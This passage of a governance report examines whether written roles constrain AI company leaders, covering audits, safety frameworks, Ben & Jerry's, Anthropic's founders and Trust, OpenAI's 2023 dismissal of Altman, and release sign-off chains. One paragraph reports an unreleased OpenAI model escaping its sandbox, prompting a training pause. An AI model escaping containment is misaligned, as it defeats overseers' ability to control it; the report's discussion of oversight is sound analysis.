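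Internal auditors can see more of a company's information than external ones, but outsiders may doubt their independence. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose giving outside auditors deep, secure access to private information, including how a company makes its safety decisions. Some reviewers now get much less access. Gomez and colleagues report that when the research organisation METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied mainly on the company's answers about detailed assumptions rather than on direct inspection of the sensitive evidence. They favour a permanent head of audit who brings in outside specialists.

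Checking the paperwork isn't enough either. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident-handling policies, but it hadn't fixed known weaknesses in its software. An auditor who checked only who was responsible for what might have found nothing wrong.

Of the six conditions, fixing the response in advance limits a leader's discretion most. A company that sets its thresholds and its rule for pausing beforehand decides when it will pause before it knows which rivals will launch, or when. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes the same advantage in the Code, which makes companies decide beforehand which capabilities would be unacceptable instead of using their discretion around the time of release. The Code, as given in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, also requires companies to estimate when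 they will reach the next level of risk, so a board that reads the framework has some warning that a hard decision is coming.

Companies have been slow to bind themselves in this way. All twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate. Campos (2025), who co-wrote that study, said in the talk *The EU Code of Practice* that no company had publicly set numerical stopping points, such as a score of 70% on a particular test, for all its risks.

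Even a company that met all six conditions would protect only those overseers who wanted to refuse. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* makes this point about corporate structures such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, which give people committed to the mission authority over safety but don't determine how they use it. An independent, well-informed committee could conclude, perhaps correctly, that the Monday release should go ahead.

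### When leaders can take the conditions away

The strongest objection to the designers' view is that leaders control most of these conditions. The chief executive normally sets the safety team's budget, and the company writes and amends its own safety framework. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI reportedly dissolved its Preparedness team, which tested whether the company's models could help with biological or cyber attacks, and left the work to senior staff in several other teams.

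Designers reply that removing a condition takes time, votes and publicity. A chief executive can overrule an adviser in an afternoon, but changing a charter takes longer, and opponents can use the delay to organise. Anthropic's rules for its Trust go further. According to Fan and Nguyen, shareholders need a large supermajority to change the Trust without its trustees' consent, and the required majority rises as the Trust gains power over the board.

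Safety frameworks have been much easier to change. Campos says that, ten days before releasing its Claude Opus 4 model, Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards to exclude theft by insiders. Anthropic said it made the change because it had reassessed the risk. Campos suspects that it also wasn't ready to meet the old standard and chose to change it rather than break it. If he is right, the rule had some force, because Anthropic wouldn't have needed to change a rule it was willing to ignore. But the rule didn't delay the release, and ten days gave critics little time to react.

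Publicity hasn't been much of a deterrent either. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds. Its reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost". They could make that criticism because the earlier pledges were public, but the four companies were willing to accept it. Each company that follows probably also has less to lose, because customers and staff who object have fewer places to go.

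The designers' reply is therefore most convincing where leaders need the consent of someone who disagrees with them. Schuett notes that Anthropic's board had to approve updates to the company's safety policy, but this requirement slows a change only if some directors need persuading.

This may be why both detailed proposals end by turning to the law. Schuett thinks society shouldn't rely on companies to set up internal audit voluntarily, and Fan and Nguyen want legislators to make the safety committee compulsory. A legal duty is harder for a chief executive to withdraw, but a duty under state corporate law would depend on where the company chose to incorporate. Most venture-backed start-ups choose Delaware, but Musk incorporated xAI in Nevada. If only some states required a safety committee, a founder could avoid the requirement by incorporating in a state that didn't.

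## The case for leaving the last word with company leaders

Some scholars, founders and executives think that binding a company's leaders tightly can do more harm than leaving them free. Sceptics and designers both treat a chief executive who gets past an overseer as a problem, but the overseer might be wrong. In the Monday case, the safety officer's extra weeks of testing might find nothing while a less careful rival pulls ahead.

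### Overseers who do too much

Sceptics expect overseers to do too little. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, agree that this can happen but warn that overseers may also do too much. They study "self-appointed mission guardians", people who can override investors for the sake of a social mission and who choose their own successors. Investors can't replace a guardian who has poor judgement. The company also can't reward guardians for serving the mission well, because a goal like benefiting humanity is too open-ended to measure. In the worst outcome, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble", guardians harm investors and set back their own cause.

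Their main example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker that the consumer-goods group Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever appointed the chief executive and kept control of finance and operations. A separate board took responsibility for the social mission and the integrity of the brand, and could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand. Nine of its eleven members chose their own colleagues and successors.

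For two decades the two sides kept their conflicts private. According to the board, it even stopped Unilever from closing a Vermont factory in 2008, which would count as constraint if the account is right. Then the arrangement broke down:

1. In July 2021, over Unilever's objections, the board had Ben & Jerry's announce that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract at the end of 2022. The board objected to sales in Israeli-controlled territories. Israeli law forbids a seller to refuse customers because of where they live, so leaving the territories in practice meant leaving Israel.
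2. At least six American states told their pension funds to sell their Unilever investments, and the licensee sued.
3. In June 2022, Unilever settled with the licensee by giving him the rights he needed to run the business in Israel and the territories for as long as he liked.
4. The board sued Unilever days later, and the two sides settled that December.
5. In 2025, Unilever moved its ice-cream brands into a separate company. The new owner imposed a nine-year term limit that removed the chair and two other independent directors, and the rest resigned rather than sign its code of conduct. Former directors are challenging the changes in court.

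The directors had wanted the sales to stop, but a man whose licence was about to expire became an owner who could sell the ice cream indefinitely.

The harm to investors is less clear. Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value around the time of the announcement, but it published disappointing results in the same period. The directors also won concessions in the settlement, including a promise to buy Palestinian almonds.

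It is also debatable whether the mission suffered because the directors had too much power. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024) argues nearly the opposite, that this two-tier structure leaves a subsidiary's mission exposed to an unchecked parent company. Unilever transferred the Israeli business over the objection of the board, which could fight the decision but not block it. The next owner then rewrote the bylaws and removed the overseers, which is close to what the sceptics would predict. With a firm veto over the transfer, the directors might have hurt investors more, but they would not have brought about the opposite of what they wanted.

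Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in November 2023, when OpenAI's directors tried to dismiss Altman. He returned, and several safety-minded researchers eventually left. Fried and Reiter concede that the directors may have had reasons other than safety.

### Is ice cream a fair comparison?

The comparison is fair in one respect. Nobody in 2000 could have guessed that the board's later members would fight Unilever over the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. AI companies are also giving power to people whose successors they can't foresee, to pursue a mission at least as vague as the board's.

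But a brand board that does nothing risks little beyond the brand and its causes, whereas a safety overseer who does nothing might let through a catastrophe. If a needless delay cost $1 billion and a disaster cost $500 billion, to use invented numbers, one refusal that prevented a disaster would make up for up to 500 mistaken ones. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that AI, "unlike ice cream", could threaten humanity, and they don't claim to know whether society is better off with or without OpenAI's guardians.

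The Ben & Jerry's dispute may also show a failure to follow the written terms. Fried and Reiter argue that the boycott fell outside the company's historical mission, which included sustainability and opposition to growth hormones in milk, and that the charter required the mission to be nonpartisan. If so, giving the board a narrower role or enforcing its limits faster might have prevented the dispute. A committee that decides only whether a model has passed specified tests has less room to exceed its role than one that protects a company's values.

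Three companies are also too few to prove much. Fried and Reiter's sample includes only Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They excluded firms without outside investors, such as Patagonia, and firms such as Hershey, whose controlling trust needs the profits to fund a school. The arrangements at two of the three companies broke down publicly, but the same count in 2020 would have included two companies and no public breakdowns. The count also leaves out any harm that guardians quietly prevented. Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

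They favour letting a large majority of investors dismiss the guardians, as Anthropic's rules allow, rather than giving leaders the last word. They accept that this weakens the guardians' ability to protect the public. They think a repeat of 2023 at OpenAI is unlikely in the short run, partly because the new directors know that engineers could take an abandoned project to another company. So although overseers could do too much, that is probably not the main danger at OpenAI today.

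### Founders as stewards of the mission

Anthropic has made a more direct case for its own leaders. In October 2026 it filed a prospectus, which describes a company to investors before a public share sale. In the filing, as quoted in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic describes its seven co-founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The founders will jointly hold a special share with just over half the votes on most shareholder matters, although the Trust will elect a majority of the directors.

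Founders know the technology and the company better than part-time directors do. They chose the mission, and with enough votes they can ignore an investor who wants them to drop it. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a leader with the final say would have less reason to withhold information from the board.

Founders who hold many votes but few shares also lose less money when they follow their consciences. Fried and Reiter point out that founders in control will give up profit if they value the cause more than their own share of the loss. They report that each Anthropic co-founder appeared to own slightly less than 2% of the company in early 2026, so each would lose less than $2 for every $100 that shareholders sacrificed. But this low personal cost also lets founders indulge pet causes at other people's expense, so they can do too much for the same reason that a guardian can.

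Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, reports that the founders' stakes could double in value when the company goes public. At $14 billion each, a decision that cut Anthropic's value by a tenth would cost every founder $1.4 billion on paper. They have promised to give most of their wealth away, so the loss should matter less to them personally, but they may still want more money to give. The trustees, by contrast, are supposed to be "financially disinterested", according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

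One objection is that stewardship depends on character, which outsiders can't check in advance. Any founder can claim to be the right steward, including Musk, who was xAI's only director. A good record helps, but the hardest decisions may involve far more money than the ones that earned the founder that record.

The founders of Ben & Jerry's, Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield, used two classes of shares to keep control after listing the company in 1984. By 1999 the share price had fallen almost 50% from its peak, which attracted buyers, and Unilever bought the company the following year. Control by committed founders didn't keep the company independent, and after the sale its mission depended on the separate board.

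Founders also leave, and Anthropic has planned for this in writing. KSL reports that once most of the founders have gone and their special share has lapsed, the board will divide into three groups whose members serve three-year terms, which will make it slower for shareholders to replace them. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the Trust to run the company at that point, but he thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. So the argument from stewardship covers only the founders' time in charge. After that, Anthropic will depend on the kind of written arrangement that its founders were supposed to improve on, and it may have much more powerful models by then.

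Even while the founders remain, the argument is a reason to protect them from shareholders who want more profit, but not to let them overrule a safety officer who wants more tests. A company could give its founders most of the votes and still require the safety officer's signature before a release.

### Restraint that may only help rivals

A founder with excellent character might still refuse to slow down because a rival would carry on. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will not "pace the frontier" (deliberately slow the advance of the most capable models) alone. It would let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals did, but it thinks the other measures need the whole industry. Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to automate AI research. A company selling shares has reasons to sound commercially ordinary, and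 Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic is understating how much it would sacrifice for safety, but these are the expectations it has given its future shareholders.

Fried and Reiter make a similar argument about overseers. They expect that if only one or two companies have guardians, other companies will rush into whatever profitable projects the guardians block. The public would gain little, and the careful companies would lose money and influence.

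On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes its two principles: the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman argue that labs need shared rules so that the cautious ones don't fall behind.

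Altman and Brockman suggest using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4, and a lower perplexity means better prediction. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed industry-wide limits based on this measure a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Altman and Brockman would tie the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do. But they don't say where it should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. The proposal doesn't bind anyone until companies settle those questions.

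OpenAI's conduct suggests that a company can sometimes stop alone, which counts against the claim that competition makes any such pause impossible. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September, OpenAI again paused training and testing of its most capable models, and said this came "at a real competitive cost". The pauses don't show that a company could pause for a year, or that a document bound OpenAI's leaders, who may simply have wanted to stop.

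The futility argument is weak because it excuses every competitor at once. Suppose two companies can each pause at a cost of $50 million, and a harm worth $200 million will follow unless both do. A company that pauses alone loses $50 million and prevents nothing. Each leader can therefore truthfully blame the other company for their own decision to go ahead, but only because the other leader is using the same excuse. If both companies paused, they would spend $100 million to prevent $200 million of harm.

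This argument supports an agreement between companies, but does little to justify leaving each leader free. An agreement works only if each company can keep to it when its chief executive would rather not. Somebody has to measure the model, report the score and refuse to let training continue past the limit, and those are written responsibilities. A company that fears acting alone can also write a rule that it must pause if its main rivals do.

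Restraint is also less futile when the danger comes from a company's own mistakes. A company that loses control of its model can do harm even if a rival has already launched a similar one. The rival may already offer customers everything the new model can do, but with safeguards that stop it from helping people make weapons. Releasing the untested model would then add a danger that the rival's launch did not create. The argument that restraint is futile is much stronger against giving up a whole line of research than against finishing a set of tests.

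### Whether documents bind leaders, and whether they should

The claim that documents do not bind leaders is about what happens when someone objects, while the claim that they should not is about who would make the better decision. If the chief executive overrules the safety officer and the model proves harmless, that is evidence that her role did not bind him. The harmless outcome doesn't settle whether it should have, which depends on what they knew at the time and how bad the harm could have been.

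The claim that written roles have no force is hard to reconcile with the claim that they let overseers do too much. Unilever got its way over Ben & Jerry's sales in Israel, but it went through lawsuits, divestments and years of conflict that it would otherwise have avoided, so the written powers of the subsidiary's board did constrain it to some extent. Similarly, a safety rule can make a company lose its lead only if the company follows the rule.

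## Can a board use its written power to dismiss the chief executive? OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on Friday 17 November 2023. Within five days he had the job back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving the board. Dismissal is the strongest power that most written allocations give to those who oversee a chief executive. This dismissal is unusually well documented because several of the people involved later testified under oath.

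### The power on paper

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a commercial company in 2019, when it needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff. The nonprofit's board controlled this company (OpenAI, 2019). All investors and employees signed agreements that the company's duty to OpenAI's charter came first, even if that cost them their whole stake. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and any profit above that amount went to the nonprofit. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes in the company, and those directors could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

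The directors therefore had no duty to put investors' returns first, and investors had no vote on who sat on the board. Under bylaws from January 2016, a majority of directors could add or remove board members, according to The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say*. They could do it in writing, without notice or a formal meeting. The board also met two of the designers' conditions for a binding role, because its independent directors owned no shares in OpenAI and Altman couldn't dismiss them on his own. But it depended on Altman and his executives for most of its information.

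By November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and president Greg Brockman, who also chaired the board. The independent directors were Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. Three other directors had left earlier that year, so a majority now took four votes instead of five. In an October 2025 deposition, Sutskever testified that for at least a year he had considered removing Altman, but had thought it unfeasible until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly with him.

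### From dismissal to return

On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever and the three independent directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes the document and much of what followed.

The board told Altman of its decision on Friday, only minutes before announcing it. In a statement published by OpenAI (2023), the board said that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made it harder for the directors to do their job. The statement gave no examples. The directors also removed Brockman as chair but expected him to stay at the company. He resigned within hours, and three senior researchers followed him. One investor told Fortune (2023) that investors had no warning.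 Microsoft, which had invested $10 billion that year, had very little warning.

Over the weekend, Microsoft and several investment firms pressed for Altman's return. One of the firms, Thrive Capital, was leading a purchase of OpenAI employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the deal in doubt. OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed without Altman, which would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. The board also held a call with Anthropic's leaders about a merger, but the companies did not merge. Sutskever recalled that the other directors were much more supportive of the idea than he was. Marketing AI Institute reported that Toner publicly disputed this and denied having arranged the call.

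By Sunday 19 November, Altman and Brockman were at OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. Murati, whom the board had chosen to replace Altman, was trying to bring him back. In a second statement, the directors said Altman's conduct had "undermined the board's ability to effectively supervise the company". Murati texted Nadella that she wasn't putting her name on it. That night the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days.

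On Monday, Microsoft said that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI team. OpenAI's staff signed a letter threatening to join them unless every director resigned and the company took both men back. They wrote that Microsoft had promised them all jobs. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Murati's name came first. Sutskever signed too, which left D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner as the only directors who hadn't. They were still a majority, because the vote to remove Altman and Brockman had reduced the board to four people.

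The board agreed to reinstate Altman on Tuesday 21 November, and he was back as chief executive by Wednesday. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive who became chair, and the economist Larry Summers. Altman and Brockman didn't get their board seats back, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct.

### What the directors knew

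Most of what the public knows about the directors' reasons comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in the spring of 2026. Musk, a co-founder who now runs a competing AI company, accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning the nonprofit mission.

Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from screenshots on Twitter. She wasn't surprised, because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things", as Lopatto (2026) reported from the trial. She concluded that Altman wasn't motivated to help the board oversee him. Field lists other subjects that directors believed Altman had misled them about or left things out of, including his ownership of OpenAI's start-up investment fund and the company's safety processes. McCauley said in a video deposition that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us",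 according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). She also described resistance to oversight and repeated crises that she blamed on Altman's behaviour.

The board therefore faced the problem in Aghion and Tirole's model, where formal authority gives little control to a superior who is seldom informed. Its directors could overrule Altman on anything, but only if they heard about it first. Two of his senior colleagues became a second source of information. Sutskever told the court that he spent about a year gathering evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying" for the board, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). At the independent directors' request, he put it into a 52-page memo and sent it to them in a disappearing email. He said he kept it from Altman because otherwise Altman "would just find a way to make [the discussions] disappear".

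The four witnesses who gave similar accounts of Altman weren't four independent sources. Sutskever relied heavily on Murati, who supplied most or all of the screenshots in the memo, and Toner said that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially advanced the board's own. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported Murati's testimony that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another. Sutskever admitted that he hadn't spoken to several colleagues named in the memo, because "it didn't occur to me". He didn't withdraw his criticism of Altman, but he said he had since learned how much firsthand knowledge matters. Toner's account of ChatGPT doesn't rely on other people's reports, since it concerns what she herself knew and when.

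The witnesses also had personal interests. Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats. Sutskever had founded a competing company by the time he testified, which might have made him harsher. But he also held a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*, so testimony that damaged the company could have cost him a great deal of money. Altman told the court that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board", as quoted in ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

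The court did not decide whether Altman had misled his directors. On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted this advisory verdict and dismissed his claims, KTVU's *Live updates* reported.

### The law firm's review

In December 2023, a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. The firm examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but no full report.

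According to OpenAI's summary, WilmerHale found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors. It also found that the old board had acted quickly, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond to its concerns. The board had expected the dismissal to ease problems within management and hadn't foreseen that it would destabilise the company.

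WilmerHale concluded that the board's public statement accurately described its reasons. This means the directors did think Altman hadn't been candid, but the summary doesn't address whether they were right. WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The quoted phrase means only that the board didn't have to dismiss him. A board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts without first showing that it has no alternative. The written power didn't require proof of misconduct, although the directors might have needed such proof to persuade the staff.

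The review's independence is also open to question. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw it, had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back, and the staff letter had suggested Taylor by name for the board. These ties don't show that either man was biased. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt their independence, and Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to O'Brien and Hadero. But a finding that Altman had to leave would have reopened the crisis that the deal had just ended, and outsiders can't check how the committee weighed the evidence without the full report. Toner and McCauley responded that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", as quoted in Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024).

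### Was it about safety?

WilmerHale's finding seems to contradict Fried and Reiter, who think safety was part of the reason for the dismissal but allow for other motives. Verfassungsblog (2026), an academic law blog, also attributes the dismissal to "integrity and safety concerns".

The two accounts can both be true. Nobody has produced good evidence that OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive because it thought a particular product was dangerous. But the directors' testimony fits well with a board that dismissed him because it didn't believe what he told it, including what he told it about safety. McCauley said the board doubted that it was really overseeing the commercial company at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". A director with that worry could vote for dismissal without objecting to any product on sale in 2023, and WilmerHale could accurately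 report that product safety wasn't the cause.

A text message from the weekend of the crisis also supports this. Altman asked Murati whether it was time to send the board the staff letter. She replied that it wouldn't matter, because the directors didn't care if everyone quit and just didn't want his "hand on agi" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can). This was her impression during a heated negotiation, not a statement by the directors. Murati later testified that her own complaints were "completely management related", so the people who wanted Altman out may have had different reasons.

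This limits what the episode can show about the Monday case. OpenAI's directors were trying to replace a chief executive they didn't trust to tell them about release decisions, not to hold back a model he wanted to release. Their written powers gave them few options short of dismissal for dealing with that distrust. An overseer who only wanted three more weeks of testing would be asking for much less, and staff might not risk their jobs to stop her.

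### Was the structure bound to fail?

Verfassungsblog calls the dismissal the first stress test of OpenAI's structure and concludes that corporate governance can do only so much to restrain the profit motive. On this reading, the directors could decide who was chief executive but did not control the resources that made the job valuable. Microsoft supplied the computing power, and a second Fortune (2023) article described the threat to withhold it as an even bigger trump card than Microsoft's money. The staff supplied the skills and, as the theory of superstakeholders stresses, held much of their wealth in shares. A better-prepared board would also have lost, though perhaps more slowly, because Microsoft would still have owned the servers.

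The size of the staff revolt supports this, as does the fact that the three remaining directors gave way while they still had a voting majority. They also needed people willing to work for Shear.

But Microsoft's position was weaker than its offer of jobs suggested. It had signalled that it wouldn't oppose Altman's return to OpenAI, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. On Monday morning, Murati asked Nadella for a public statement of support so that OpenAI wouldn't lose researchers "to Demis [Hassabis of Google DeepMind] or Elon [Musk]". If she was right, some staff would have gone to Microsoft's competitors if OpenAI had collapsed. Microsoft therefore had its own reasons to want a settlement, and a board with more support inside OpenAI could probably have bargained for more.

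One of the directors stayed on the board, Altman lost his own seat for almost four months, and he had to submit to an investigation he would presumably have preferred to avoid. These consequences were small compared with what the directors wanted, but they meet this report's test for constraint.

### Did the board mishandle a workable power?

Sutskever said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. He had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way about Altman's dismissal, and he was badly wrong.

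The choice of successor may have been the board's most damaging mistake. On Friday the directors expressed "the utmost confidence" in Murati, whose complaints had helped persuade them to act. According to Toner, however, Murati didn't want to serve unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, and she seemed uninterested in telling her team that her conversations with directors had been a significant factor. "She was waiting to see which way the wind would blow," Toner testified, "and she didn't realize that she was the wind." Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm that drew lessons for other boards from the episode, counts Murati among the more than 90% of employees who rebelled. The directors then had to look for a replacement during the crisis, and at least two candidates reportedly declined before Shear accepted.

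If poor handling was the problem, a better-prepared board could make a dismissal last. It would check the main allegations with the people named in them and give the chief executive a chance to answer. It would find a successor ready to defend the decision to staff, and tell employees enough to explain why the decision was necessary. It might also wait until a large sale of staff shares was complete.

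But preparation takes time and involves more people, any of whom might warn the chief executive. Suppose each person the board consults has an independent 10% chance of warning him. The chance that he finds out is then 41% if the board consults five people and 65% if it consults ten. An early warning might have stopped the dismissal in 2023, because it needed the votes of all four directors who supported it. If one of them had changed sides before the vote, the board would have split three to three, and Sutskever did change sides within days of signing. Secrecy probably made the dismissal possible, but it also made the decision hard to defend afterwards.

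A board can reduce this problem by preparing before it considers dismissing anyone. For example, if an outside firm already conducts a yearly review of what the chief executive tells the directors, a new inquiry doesn't suggest that the board is planning a dismissal. The board can also keep an up-to-date succession plan and get to know senior staff and major partners. OpenAI's independent directors seem to have done little of this. Sutskever said he saw McCauley at the offices about as often as the board met, and that he had rarely spoken with Toner or McCauley in 2023.

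### Did the staff have good reasons?

The dismissal might also have worked as written, and the staff then reversed it because they thought the board was wrong. The directors had the authority to remove Altman, and he did lose his job. His employees then used a power of their own, the freedom to leave. On this reading, a better-prepared board's success would depend on the strength of its case, which is roughly what one would want.

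In the letter, staff questioned the board's competence. They wrote that the way the board had removed Altman and Brockman had "jeopardized all of this work", and that the directors weren't able to oversee OpenAI. They also complained about the abrupt replacement of Murati, in a passage that InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* quotes. WilmerHale later criticised the process in similar but milder terms.

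Some people signed to protect the mission. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. She thought Altman's return was the best way to keep OpenAI from falling apart. Sutskever called his own switch a "Hail Mary", according to Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI's Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case*. He said he hadn't been worried about losing his shares. Both could support Altman's return without approving of how he had treated the board.

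However, the signatures are poor evidence that the staff had weighed the case against Altman, because hardly any of them had seen it. The board had published only a few sentences, with no examples. Murati and Sutskever knew far more than their colleagues, and when both signed, employees could reasonably infer that the case was weak. But Sutskever still thought he had been right about Altman's conduct.

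Employees had a financial reason to sign the letter, as well as loyalty. Shares that an employee could sell for $1 million at the planned valuation of $86 billion would have fetched only about $340,000 at the $29 billion valuation from earlier in 2023. The sale depended on the company staying intact, so someone who cared only about money would have signed, and so would someone like Campbell. Once most colleagues had signed, anyone who refused would also have stood out in a company that Altman might soon be running again. Because 97% of the staff signed, we can't tell from the letter how many people did so for each reason.

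The staff's response depended heavily on the terms of their choice. They were choosing between Altman and the apparent collapse of their company, with almost no explanation of why he had to go. If Murati had spoken to them in person on Friday evening, explained her part in the decision and promised that the share sale would go ahead, some of the 747 would probably have decided differently. It is much less certain that enough of them would have, because Altman and Brockman would still have been leaving and Microsoft would still have had jobs to offer.

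### After the return

In March 2024, OpenAI announced the review's findings and said that Altman would rejoin the board. It also added three more directors with experience of running large organisations, tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline. The hotline gave directors a way to hear from staff without going through the chief executive, which the old board had lacked. But Campbell worried that the directors who replaced Toner and McCauley didn't have the same experience of safety.

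Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) judged that the nonprofit's board could in theory dismiss Altman again, but that he had made this extremely unlikely by bringing it much more tightly under his control. The restructuring of October 2025 then raised the threshold for removing the chief executive from a simple majority of the nonprofit's board to two-thirds of the commercial company's non-employee directors, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026). The higher threshold would not have prevented Altman's dismissal in 2023, when all three of the board's non-employee directors voted to dismiss him.

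## Do sign-off rules hold when a model is due for release?

A safety officer who wants three more weeks of testing needs a rule that prevents a model's release without the right approval, and the company has to follow that rule even when a launch date is near. She doesn't need the power to dismiss the chief executive. Since 2022, several launches at OpenAI and Google have tested rules of this kind. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also halted or postponed the training of new models, though it isn't obvious whether they did so because of a written document.

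### Who approves a release

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares companies' frameworks and lists accountability among their shared features, describing it as "intentions" to set up internal and external oversight. The companies have acted on these intentions by setting up quite different approval chains.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from several departments, recommends which safeguards a model needs. The chief executive, or someone he designates, can approve or reject the recommendation, so it is not binding. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. Under OpenAI's agreements with two state attorneys general, the committee may demand further safeguards or halt a release, according to *Not For Private Gain* (2026), a report by critics of OpenAI's restructuring.

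Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, whose job is to see that the company follows its safety policy. Under the May 2025 version, the chief executive and this officer decided together whether a model had crossed a danger threshold and whether its safeguards were good enough. They then told the board and the Trust before going ahead. Read literally, the policy let the officer block a release by not agreeing. Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026 but kept the officer.

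The sign-off chains at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are vaguer. The table gives the date of each company's document because most companies revise theirs often.

| Company and document | Who reviews | Who decides | Who could stop a release that leadership wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safety Advisory Group (advice only) | Chief executive or a delegate | The board's Safety and Security Committee |
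| Anthropic, May 2025 | Internal teams, with comments from experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The officer, by withholding agreement |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Staff who prepare a safety case | An "appropriate" governance body, such as an internal council | That body, though it is part of the company |
| Meta, February 2025 | Internal and external experts (advice only) | Senior leaders | Nobody named |
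| xAI, August 2025 | "Risk owners" for particular dangers | Not clearly specified | Nobody named |

Only OpenAI's chain includes someone outside management who can say no to a particular release. Anthropic only had to inform its board and Trust, although both have other powers over its leaders. The Anthropic officer's independence is also limited. Jared Kaplan, who took the role in October 2024, is one of the company's seven founders and its chief science officer. He has the standing to disagree with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, but he also has a founder's stake in the company. If his job includes running research, the EU Code's model arrangement would not let him be the executive who monitors risk.

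### The disputed GPT-4 approvals

Before OpenAI had a Preparedness Framework, it shared a Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, which was supposed to review new models before they reached the public. In March 2025, The Wall Street Journal published an excerpt from Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* that describes three occasions when something went wrong.

- In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one.
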